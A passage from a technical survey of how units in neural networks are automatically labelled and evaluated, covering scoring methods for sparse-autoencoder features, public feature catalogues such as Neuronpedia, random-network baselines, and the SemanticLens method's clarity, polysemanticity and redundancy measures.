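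The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was the scorer for simulation, fuzzing and detection. The last column gives the rank correlation between each score and people's ratings of 81 labels.

| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
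| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | no estimate | 0.34 |

Fuzzing therefore agreed with people better than simulation did, at less than a fifth of the cost. Writing the labels costs even less, about $200 per million features, so by these estimates checking a label by fuzzing costs over 30 times as much as writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent $5 on labelling 540 features and nine times as much, $45, on scoring them. Many studies score a random sample of only 100 or 200 features. This gives a fair estimate of a catalogue's average quality but doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong.

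In one of Paulo and colleagues' standard set-ups, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. With a typical label, the scorer therefore got about one passage in four wrong. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger explainer, scored about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels written by people.

The methods can also disagree sharply about the same label. One feature is active on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because…", and the explainer described it as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise a highlighted "is" as a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb and the label didn't specify the contexts in which the feature is active. The label for another feature, which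 responds to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to identify the active parts of the address when the label described only the kind of text.

### Public collections of labelled features

Cheap labelling has made very large collections possible. The best-known is Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up a feature, read its label and see the passages that activate it. It began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of a small version of GPT-2, and for a while it was a game in which players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the site had over 60 million features and other units from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. The share of units with a label can't be calculated from these totals, since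 one unit can have several explanations.

By late 2026, Neuronpedia listed about 40 models, counting variants of the same model separately, and let users search over 50 million units. Newer additions include SAEs for Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.

One of the largest sets on the site is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The basic set has 12 SAEs per layer, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 256,000 features) and two levels of sparsity, which makes more than 1.6 million features per layer. Four layers of each model also have dictionaries of up to a million features.

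These totals count many concepts more than once. SAEs of different sizes describe the same activity, and when McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from several layers, they found features on different layers that represented roughly the same concept. The number of features in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts its models have learned. The supply of features has also grown, although the Google DeepMind team had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

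### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The label depends on which passages are given to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues labelled the same features twice, once from only the strongest activations and once from a sample of all activations. For one feature, the strongest activations produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the feature also responded to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The label from the wider sample scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the label from the strongest activations.

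For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. Given the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a clear label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89. With the wider sample, it wrote about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", and the label scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Across features, sampling from all activations gave higher scores on average, but no single sampling rule was best for every feature.

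A label that is too narrow leaves out part of what a unit responds to, so a reader of the overview may think that a polysemantic unit has only one meaning. A label that is too broad makes different units look alike, so merging them can lose real distinctions, as it could with the three "dog" units in the toy layer.

Standard scores often miss the second error because half of the test passages activate the feature, while in ordinary text perhaps one passage in a thousand does. As with the "buffet" neuron, false matches in ordinary text then outnumber true ones even when the rate of false matches is low. A label that also fits 5% of the inactive passages would fit about 50 of them for every passage that activates the feature.

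Random passages also include few hard negatives. If a feature responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river, the label "the word 'bank'" would score almost perfectly, because few random passages contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking hard negatives from passages that activate similar features, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish similar features.

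Example images can also mislead an explainer. If a feature responds to branches, its top images may all contain birds, and the explainer may name the birds. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compared labels based on example images with labels from a method that needs none. They gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one feature's direction to its activity and asked the model what it saw. Among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most, they found 125 for which the blank-image method described a background and the image-based method named an animal, even though the explainer was given a heatmap of where the feature was active. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced the number of such features to about 20.

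The blank-image labels were less accurate overall, so this method is better for checking image-based labels than for replacing them. Image-based labels tended to be better when the two methods agreed. Showing the model the top images and adding the feature's direction gave the best labels on most measures, but it didn't remove the bias. When the explainer saw heatmaps, 116 of the 300 labels still named an animal.

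An explainer can also label a unit that should have no label. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, let their explainer return "Unlabelable" when the top sentences had no clear common thread. One of their features was active on sentences about the football club Ajax, ships called HMS Ajax and the Greek hero. The label "Ajax" predicts the feature's activations well, but a reader who takes it to mean the football club will be wrong about the sentences on the ships and the hero.

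Some features have no simple description in terms of their input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no obvious theme except that such words are likely to come next. For such cases they developed a fifth score, intervention scoring, which measures how much easier it is to guess a feature's label from text the model writes while the feature is turned up. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so a poor score from the standard loop doesn't always mean that a feature has no describable role.

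### Specificity and sensitivity

Two different things can go wrong between a label and its unit. Specificity asks how often the concept is present when the unit is active. Sensitivity asks how often the unit is active when the concept is present. Suppose 100 passages mention dogs, and a unit labelled "dog" is active on 40 passages, of which 38 mention dogs. Its specificity is 38/40, or 95%, and its sensitivity is 38/100, or 38%. (Medical statistics uses "specificity" differently, for the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

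The passages that activate a unit can reveal its specificity but not its sensitivity, because they exclude the 62 dog passages that did not activate it. Many uses of a catalogue depend on sensitivity. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only some harmful requests, its inactivity is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. They had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the label) to 3 (the label cleanly describes it). Strong activations almost always fitted the label, but weaker ones fitted less well. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers had picked the four features for their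 simple meanings, so the results are weak evidence about a typical feature.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes sensitivity as harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check, the paper used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

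Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to test the sensitivity of thousands of features. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They left the feature's label out of the prompt so that they would test only the feature. When a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, the feature may be insensitive or the label may be inaccurate. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

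They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages did not explain these failures. People who compared them with real activating passages, without knowing which was which, rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its other examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

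The true share of insensitive features may be higher. Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, dropping those that were rarely active or that stopped responding when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens. They acknowledge that this filtering may favour simpler features.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to cases that a more specific feature has taken over. For example, a "maths" feature might not respond to algebra because an "algebra" feature does. A larger dictionary may therefore provide more labels but make it less safe to read each one as "active whenever this concept appears".

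### Are features easier to label than neurons?

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write labels and predict activations. The features scored significantly higher on average, and they also scored higher for specificity on a 0-to-3 scale. They came from a dictionary of about a million features. Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million, lacked features for some concepts the model could discuss.

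They also checked whether the SAE's features were just copies of neurons. The SAE took its input from the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer of a language model adds to, so a feature could in principle be a copy of one neuron in an earlier layer. They compared a random subset of features with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means that a straight-line prediction from that neuron accounts for at most 9% of the feature's variance. Most features were therefore not copies of any one neuron, although they may still combine several.

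Other comparisons gave similar results. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored well above neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, identified the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, both in Gemma 2 2B and in an SAE with 16,000 features. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units in the base model and about 18% in the SAE.

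This last comparison is less fair than it looks. The base model's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which Templeton and colleagues say have no particular meaning of their own. The layer also has only 2,304 of them, so a top 80 covers 3.5% of the layer but only 0.5% of the SAE.

Training a language model to have sparse activations is another way, besides using an SAE, to get units that are easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a small language model in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. Its neurons scored 0.866 on a detection test where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667, and those in a narrower ordinary model scored 0.565. A catalogue of such a sparse model would describe its actual components, with no reconstruction error from an SAE, but this approach can't help with models already trained in the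 ordinary way.

### What random networks show about label scores

A high label score is supposed to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, which produced networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activity of both the original and the random networks, then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

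In the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can produce low scores when there is nothing to find.

A network with random weights still turns a given word into the same vector every time. An SAE can therefore find a direction that is active only on "however", and the label "the word 'however'" will predict its activations very well. The label is accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

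Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, they computed the share $p_i$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token *i*, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract properties, and stayed lower in random networks. But entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, because a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3 bits.

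Other results suggest that the problem depends on the model and the data. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' smallest models, random networks also scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also point to earlier work on chess-playing networks, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A single word is often a concept in itself, but no single symbol in the record of a chess game corresponds to a useful concept such as a fork.

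Randomising the SAE instead of the network gives a different result. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for an untrained SAE scored only about 0.55. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. When they kept each feature's decoder direction close to its random start, labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

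That result is weaker evidence against label scores than it seems. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. More importantly, the encoder was trained, and it determines when a feature is active. Label scores depend only on this, so they could stay high even if the decoder directions were poor. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder weights instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

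They describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend reporting such baselines alongside the scores of any new SAE. For a catalogue, the most informative baseline would be a second catalogue made in the same way from a randomised copy of the model. Labels that appear in both catalogues are poor evidence of what the model learned in training.

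## Placing every unit in one searchable space of meanings

Word labels are hard to compare. Exact text matching misses synonyms and doesn't show that "wheel" is closer to "tyre" than to "grass". An alternative is to give each unit a position in a space where nearby points have similar meanings, and to attach words afterwards. SemanticLens, a method from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, does this for image networks. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues describe it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that August.

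### From images to a vector

SemanticLens needs a second model that turns images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar images get similar embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used Mobile-CLIP, a compact version of CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. The method has four steps.

1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the images that activate each unit most strongly, usually 30 of them.
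2. Crop each image to the part the unit responds to. A technique called Concept Relevance Propagation traces the unit's activation back to the pixels and scores each one. The crop includes every pixel that scores above 1% of the highest score.
3. Embed each crop.
4. Average the embeddings.

The result is one vector for unit *k*:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

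where $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the unit's set of crops and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is the embedding of crop *x*.

Cropping matters because a unit for eyes and a unit for noses respond to many of the same photographs of faces. The full photographs would give the two units nearly the same vector, but the crops show eyes for one unit and noses for the other. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds. If a dog unit's crops include grass, a sofa or snow, these differ from crop to crop and partly cancel out.

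Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, had already placed units from several networks in one space by averaging image embeddings. But they had to build the space from records of which units in a reference network respond to the same images. CLIP provides a ready-made space that people can also search with words.

### Searching and labelling

Both searching and labelling compare a unit's vector with the embedding of a text. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

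$$s(x, y) = \frac{\langle x, y \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert_2 \, \lVert y \rVert_2}$$

Some units have vectors that are fairly similar to almost any text. SemanticLens corrects for this by subtracting the unit's similarity to an empty prompt, such as "an image of a close up of" with nothing after it. The alignment between unit *k* and text *t* is therefore

$$a_k(t) = s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

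where $\vartheta_t$ is the embedding of the text and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ that of the empty prompt. A search keeps the text fixed and looks for the best unit. Labelling keeps the unit fixed and looks for the best text on a list *T*:

$$\text{search: } k^* = \arg\max_k \, a_k(t) \qquad\qquad \text{label: } t^* = \arg\max_{t \in T} \, a_k(t)$$

Suppose someone searches for "watermark". Unit A has a similarity of 0.24 to this word and 0.23 to the empty prompt, while unit B has similarities of 0.22 and 0.15. A would come first if units were ranked by similarity to the word alone. Subtracting the similarity to the empty prompt gives an alignment of 0.01 for A and 0.07 for B, so B comes first.

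In labelling, the correction subtracts the same amount from every word's score for a given unit, so it can't change which word scores highest. It only affects whether the unit gets a label, since a unit whose best alignment falls below a threshold stays unlabelled. Dreyer and colleagues set this threshold at 0, 0.01 or 0.025 in different analyses, so the share of units labelled would differ between them even for the same network and word list.

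A search for "person" in ResNet50v2, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, returned one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin. Searches for "watermark" and "bioluminescence" also found matching units. But a search always returns something, because some unit must align best with the query. A search for "Hamburg" returned units that respond to ships and harbours. Dreyer and colleagues describe these units as representing the city, but they may well respond to any harbour.

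### What the overview of ResNet50v2 showed

ResNet50v2 has 2,048 units in the last layer before its output. Dreyer and colleagues drew these units as points on a two-dimensional map, grouped them into 60 clusters and gave each cluster the label that best fitted its average vector. Units for animals ended up on the left of the map and units for transport in the centre.

The labels used for counting came from a list of several hundred everyday words for colours, textures, animals, objects, scenes, plants, food and parts of things. The most common label was "dog", with 146 units, or about 7% of the layer. "Insect" came next with 34, followed by "food" with 32 and "bird" with 31.

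The number of dog units depends heavily on the list, which contains no dog breeds, although ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds as classes. A unit for beagles and a unit for huskies would both count as "dog". The 146 units therefore show how much of the layer has to do with dogs, but not how many units do the same thing.

Gaps in the overview are harder to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues report that no unit encodes Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle, and suggest that more training data could help. The evidence for this gap is weak. Their supplementary notes describe using these names as labels only for units that matter to the class "ox". Each of those units got only the best-fitting of 56 labels, which included "black", "short fur" and "horns", so a unit that responded to black Angus cattle could easily have been labelled "black".

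CLIP may also be poor at telling the breeds apart. *LiteEmbed* (2026) examined how CLIP arranges the names of cat and dog breeds, vehicles and foods. The embeddings vary most along a direction that separates broad categories, such as cats from cars, while differences between breeds appear along directions with less variation. If cattle breeds follow the same pattern, "Angus" and "Hereford" will get similar scores for any unit, and small errors could determine which scores higher.

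Some units that mattered for "ox" matched none of the 56 labels. Dreyer and colleagues looked at their images by hand and found one unit for Indian people (number 179), one for palm trees (1569) and one for watermarks (800). All three often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen, for example when a farmer is ploughing a field, but the list of labels had no entry for people, palm trees or watermarks. The watermark unit also mattered for the classes "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe".

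The paper also describes unit 179 as responding to long-furred animals on green grass. It doesn't explain how this fits with the unit's link to Indian people. One of the unit numbers may be a mistake, or the unit may be polysemantic.

SemanticLens computes the vectors automatically, but people still wrote the lists of concepts and inspected the units that the lists had missed. Fraunhofer HHI's (2025) description of the method as functioning "without human intervention" is true of the computation but not of this other work.

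### How accurate the labels are

To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues had an image generator make 40 pictures for every label on a list, then measured how strongly these pictures activated each unit. If $\bar{a}_k(t)$ is the average activation of unit *k* on pictures of label *t*, the label's score is

$$\phi(k,t) = \frac{\bar{a}_k(t) - \min_{t'} \bar{a}_k(t')}{\max_{t'} \bar{a}_k(t') - \min_{t'} \bar{a}_k(t')}$$

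The label whose pictures activate the unit most scores 1, and the one whose pictures activate it least scores 0. The table gives average scores for 200 units in the penultimate layer of ResNet50v2. Paco is a dataset of everyday objects and their parts.

| List of labels | Number of labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paco | 531 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
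| Broden | 1,344 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

SemanticLens labels units about as well as the older methods. Averaged over all three lists and five networks, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.51 for INVERT. Its main advantage is therefore that people can search and compare the vectors.

In the first block of layers, SemanticLens's labels scored between 0.51 and 0.58, while random labels scored about 0.5. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the lists of labels don't suit these early units. If no label fits a unit, its best and worst labels produce similar activations, and even a random label can score well. An overview of early layers would need a different list, or perhaps a different method.

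The score also does not detect labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. None of the three lists was used for the count of 146 dog units, so the test is only indirect evidence for that overview.

### Errors that come from the embedding model

The choice of embedding model affects the labels too. In the same test, SemanticLens averaged 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with OpenAI's original CLIP and 0.49 with a version trained on the public LAION dataset. Any concept the embedding model represents badly will also be misplaced on the map.

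CLIP has many such weaknesses. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and found hundreds of features that contributed to its predictions in unexpected ways. Many involved words with several meanings, compound nouns or text printed inside images. If CLIP places a photograph of a shop sign reading "bread" close to actual bread, a unit in another network that responds to such signs could be labelled "bread". The map would not show that the mistake came from CLIP.

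*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that some of the problems come from CLIP's design. CLIP reduces each image or text to a single vector of length 1, which limits how well it can represent how things are combined, such as their relative positions. If two different images have the same vector, no later calculation using only those vectors can distinguish them.

The embedding model may represent specialised subjects poorly. For a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions. They note that no suitable model may exist for some niche subjects.

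### Comparing two networks

Units from different networks can share one map, because their positions depend only on images and the embedding model. To measure how much of network *M*'s catalogue also appears in network *N*, SemanticLens finds the most similar unit in *N* for each unit in *M* and averages the similarities:

$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{k \in M} \max_{j \in N} \, s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

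The score can change when the two networks are swapped. Suppose *M* has units for dogs and wheels, and *N* has identical ones plus a unit for grass, whose similarity to the nearest unit in *M* is 0.4. Then $S_{M \to N}$ is 1, because every unit in *M* has an identical one in *N*, but $S_{N \to M}$ is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.8. The score also gives more weight to concepts that have many units. In ResNet50v2, the 146 dog units would contribute 146 terms to the average, compared with one term for a concept that has a single unit.

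This comparison needs no labels, so the embedding model doesn't have to handle text. Dreyer and colleagues used DINOv2, which works only with images. By their measure, ResNet50's last layer was more similar to VGG-16's than to the smaller ResNet34's, even though VGG-16 has a different design.

A single score can't show which concepts differ, so they also compared the units of ResNet50v2 and ResNet50 on the map. The networks have the same architecture, but ResNet50v2 went through its training images 600 times, compared with 90 for ResNet50. Both have units for birds, but they differ on the Komondor, a dog whose white, corded coat looks like a mop. ResNet50 has a unit for mop-like textures that helps it recognise both Komondors and mops, according to relevance scores, which estimate how much a unit contributes to a prediction. ResNet50v2 has a unit specifically for Komondors. Another unit in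 ResNet50 responds to a spotted texture shared by burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers.

The label counts support the same conclusion. ResNet50v2 has relatively more units for whole animals and fewer for parts of animals than ResNet50. Longer training may make units more specific to one class, but the training recipes may also have differed in other ways.

The mop unit's images would probably suggest a single concept, white cords, although the unit might seem polysemantic from the class names "Komondor" and "mop" alone.

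### Measuring how clear a unit is

The embeddings of a unit's individual crops show whether its examples have much in common. Dreyer and colleagues define clarity as the average similarity between all pairs of crops:

$$\text{clarity}_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} s(v_i, v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of the unit's crop *i* and *n* is the number of crops. Low clarity can mean that a unit has two separate meanings, or that it has one that is vague or abstract. To tell these cases apart, they use a clustering program to split the crops into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and compare the groups:

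$$\text{polysemanticity}_k = 1 - s\left(\sum_{i \in G_1} v_i, \; \sum_{i \in G_2} v_i\right)$$

Suppose a unit has 15 crops of cat faces and 15 of car fronts. Crops of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and crops of different kinds 0.3. Its clarity is 0.54 and its polysemanticity is 0.63. A second unit has 30 crops that are all moderately alike, with a similarity of 0.54 for every pair. It has the same clarity, but splitting its crops into equal groups gives a polysemanticity of only 0.05. (They also define a measure of redundancy, based on how similar each unit is to its nearest neighbour.)

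Three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, tested whether these numbers match what people see.

- **Similarity:** participants saw three sets of images, two from the same unit and one from another, and picked the odd one out. They also rated how similar it was to the rest.
- **Clarity:** participants rated how easy it was to see a common theme in a set of images, and chose the clearer of two sets.
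- **Polysemanticity:** participants said whether a unit's images had one theme, two, three or more, or none.

The computed measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, participants were right 86% of the time, and a program that compared the embeddings was right over 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues caution that people on the site often rush through tasks, so other people might do better.

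The paper reports over 218 participants. Its supplementary notes list 306 completed sets of answers, with 218 left after filtering. Most filters removed people who did badly on questions with a known answer, which is a reasonable way to exclude guessing. But the similarity study also dropped people whose confidence did not fall as they rated the images more similar. Selecting answers by the pattern the researchers expected could have raised the correlations somewhat.

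By these measures, vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had less clear units than ResNets. A likely reason is that the transformer layers studied don't end in a ReLU, so their units can take negative as well as positive values, which makes it easier for one unit to carry several signals. Part of the difference could also come from the method, because Concept Relevance Propagation didn't yet work for vision transformers and Dreyer and colleagues cropped the transformers' images using enlarged activation maps. All three user studies used units from ResNets, so they don't show how well the measures match human judgment for transformers.

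*From What to How* trains a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on CLIP's last layer and uses the SemanticLens formula to label those features instead of the transformer's own units.

Training an ordinary network differently can also make its units clearer. A penalty on active units raised average clarity in all four networks that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues tested, for example from 45% to 60% in ResNet34. Longer training has a less consistent effect. ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer than ResNet50, has clearer units, but when they trained ResNet34 on 26 classes, its clarity fell slightly, from 46% after 40 passes through the data to 43% after 400.

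### What averaging hides

A unit's position on the map comes from one average, which can hide a second meaning. The vector of the cat-and-car unit lies between cats and cars. Park and colleagues noted the same effect for polysemantic units in their own space. SemanticLens will give the unit a single label, perhaps "cat", and a search for "car" may rank it below units that respond only to cars. The map shows such a unit as one point, though the polysemanticity score can flag it.

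*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) deals with the same problem in language models by clustering the texts that activate a unit and labelling each cluster separately. A catalogue can then list the unit under each of its meanings. But the user has to choose the number of clusters in advance, so a unit with one meaning may get two labels with nearly the same meaning.

Averaging also fails when something irrelevant appears in most of the examples. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in the cartons. Cropping doesn't help much when the cat is inside the box. For each activating image, their method therefore finds a similar image that activates the unit only weakly, such as a cat without a carton, and subtracts part of what the two have in common:

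$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma \, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle \, \phi^-$$

Here $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the embeddings of the activating image and the similar image, both scaled to length 1, and γ sets how much to subtract. Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions, the first image is 0.6 carton and 0.8 cat, and the second is pure cat. The uncorrected label would be "cat". With γ = 0.5, the cat part shrinks to 0.4 while the carton part stays at 0.6, so the label becomes "carton".

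Bouanani and colleagues report that such contrasting images made labels more accurate and specific, including for a network that detects skin cancer. But the directions for real concepts are rarely perpendicular. If those for "carton" and "cat" overlap, subtracting "cat" also removes some of "carton", so a larger γ isn't always better.

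## Why many units carry the same concept

Some of the 146 "dog" units in ResNet50v2 may share a label only because the word list was coarse. But networks also develop units that respond to nearly the same thing, and sparse autoencoders add more repetition. The number of concepts in a catalogue therefore depends on which repeats people merge.

### Where the repetition comes from

A layer with more units than its task requires can contain near-copies of the same unit, and ordinary training does little to prevent them. If two units that respond to dogs each contribute half as much to the output as one would alone, the prediction stays the same.

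Training with dropout can reward a network for carrying the same concept in several units. Suppose dropout switches each unit off 40% of the time. A concept carried by only one unit is then available 60% of the time. With two units, at least one is on 84% of the time, and with three, 94%.

Different layers can also carry the same concept, as in Gemma Scope 2. A direction that an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. SAEs trained on ten successive layers may all find that direction, and a catalogue of the whole model would then list one concept ten times. Researchers have also matched features from layer to layer in Geneformer, a model of gene activity.

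The last reason applies only to SAEs, whose designers choose how many features to train. A dictionary with a million features has far more entries than most people's lists of broad concepts. Many of the extra features become narrower versions or combinations of concepts that a smaller dictionary already had.

### Measuring redundancy

SemanticLens gives each unit a vector that represents the average meaning of its example images. Dreyer and colleagues measure redundancy by finding each unit's most similar neighbour and averaging these similarities over all *m* units:

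$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{j \neq k} \, s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

Here $\vartheta_k$ is the vector of unit *k* and *s* is cosine similarity. Suppose a layer has four units with these vectors:

| Unit | Vector | Nearest neighbour | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | Dog fur | 0.8 |
| Dog fur | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Dog | 0.8 |
| Fur | (0, 1, 0) | Dog fur | 0.6 |
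| Wheel | (0, 0, 1) | none closer than the rest | 0 |

The redundancy is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/4, or 0.55. This doesn't mean that 55% of the units are copies. The score also can't be converted into a number of concepts, because it depends only on each unit's nearest neighbour. A layer of four identical units scores 1, and so does a layer of two identical pairs, although the first has one concept and the second has two.

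Among networks trained on all of ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in larger and wider ones, such as ResNet101. Narrow networks such as ResNet18 had more polysemantic units, perhaps because they have too few units for each concept to have its own. The effect of width may be partly arithmetic, since adding a unit to a layer can make an existing unit's nearest neighbour closer but never farther away. Even units with random meanings would therefore tend to score as more redundant in a wide layer.

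Experiments on networks of fixed width avoid most of this problem. Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks on 26 ImageNet classes and changed one part of training at a time. The table gives redundancy in percent before and after each change.

| Network | Adding dropout | Adding a sparsity penalty | Two classes instead of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 84.3 → 83.4 | 84.4 → 44.8 | 83.6 → 95.0 |
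| ResNet50 | 88.9 → 89.6 | 89.1 → 70.7 | 88.3 → 93.8 |
| VGG-13 | 81.6 → 85.1 | 81.6 → 52.9 | 81.5 → 82.2 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 79.1 → 81.6 | 79.1 → 82.8 | 78.9 → 83.8 |

The last column is the best evidence that the networks have more units than the task needs. When they only had to tell animals from objects, redundancy rose in all four, presumably because the easier task needed fewer distinct concepts. Dropout raised redundancy in both VGG networks but made little difference in the ResNets.

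The sparsity penalty, which discourages strong activations, greatly reduced redundancy in three networks but slightly increased it in the fourth. Some of the reduction may come from how the researchers chose units to measure. They left out units that never contributed more than 0.5% to a prediction, and the penalty could push more units below that threshold, leaving each remaining unit with fewer others to resemble.

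Longer training also reduced redundancy somewhat. In ResNet34 it fell from 85.3% after about 40 passes through the data to 82.4% after 400.

### Same meaning, different job

Two units with similar examples may still do different things in the network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. An embedding model may place the two kinds of stripes close together, so an overview could merge the two units under "stripes". But in a network that has to tell the two animals apart, one unit may support the answer "zebra" and the other "boarfish". Dreyer and colleagues therefore distinguish semantic redundancy, which their formula measures, from functional redundancy, where one unit could replace the other.

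Merging the stripe units is reasonable in a summary of what the network responds to. Deleting one of them as a spare would be a mistake, because the network might then confuse the two animals. To find out whether units are interchangeable, researchers need to compare the units' activations on the same inputs and their effects on the output.

### Feature splitting

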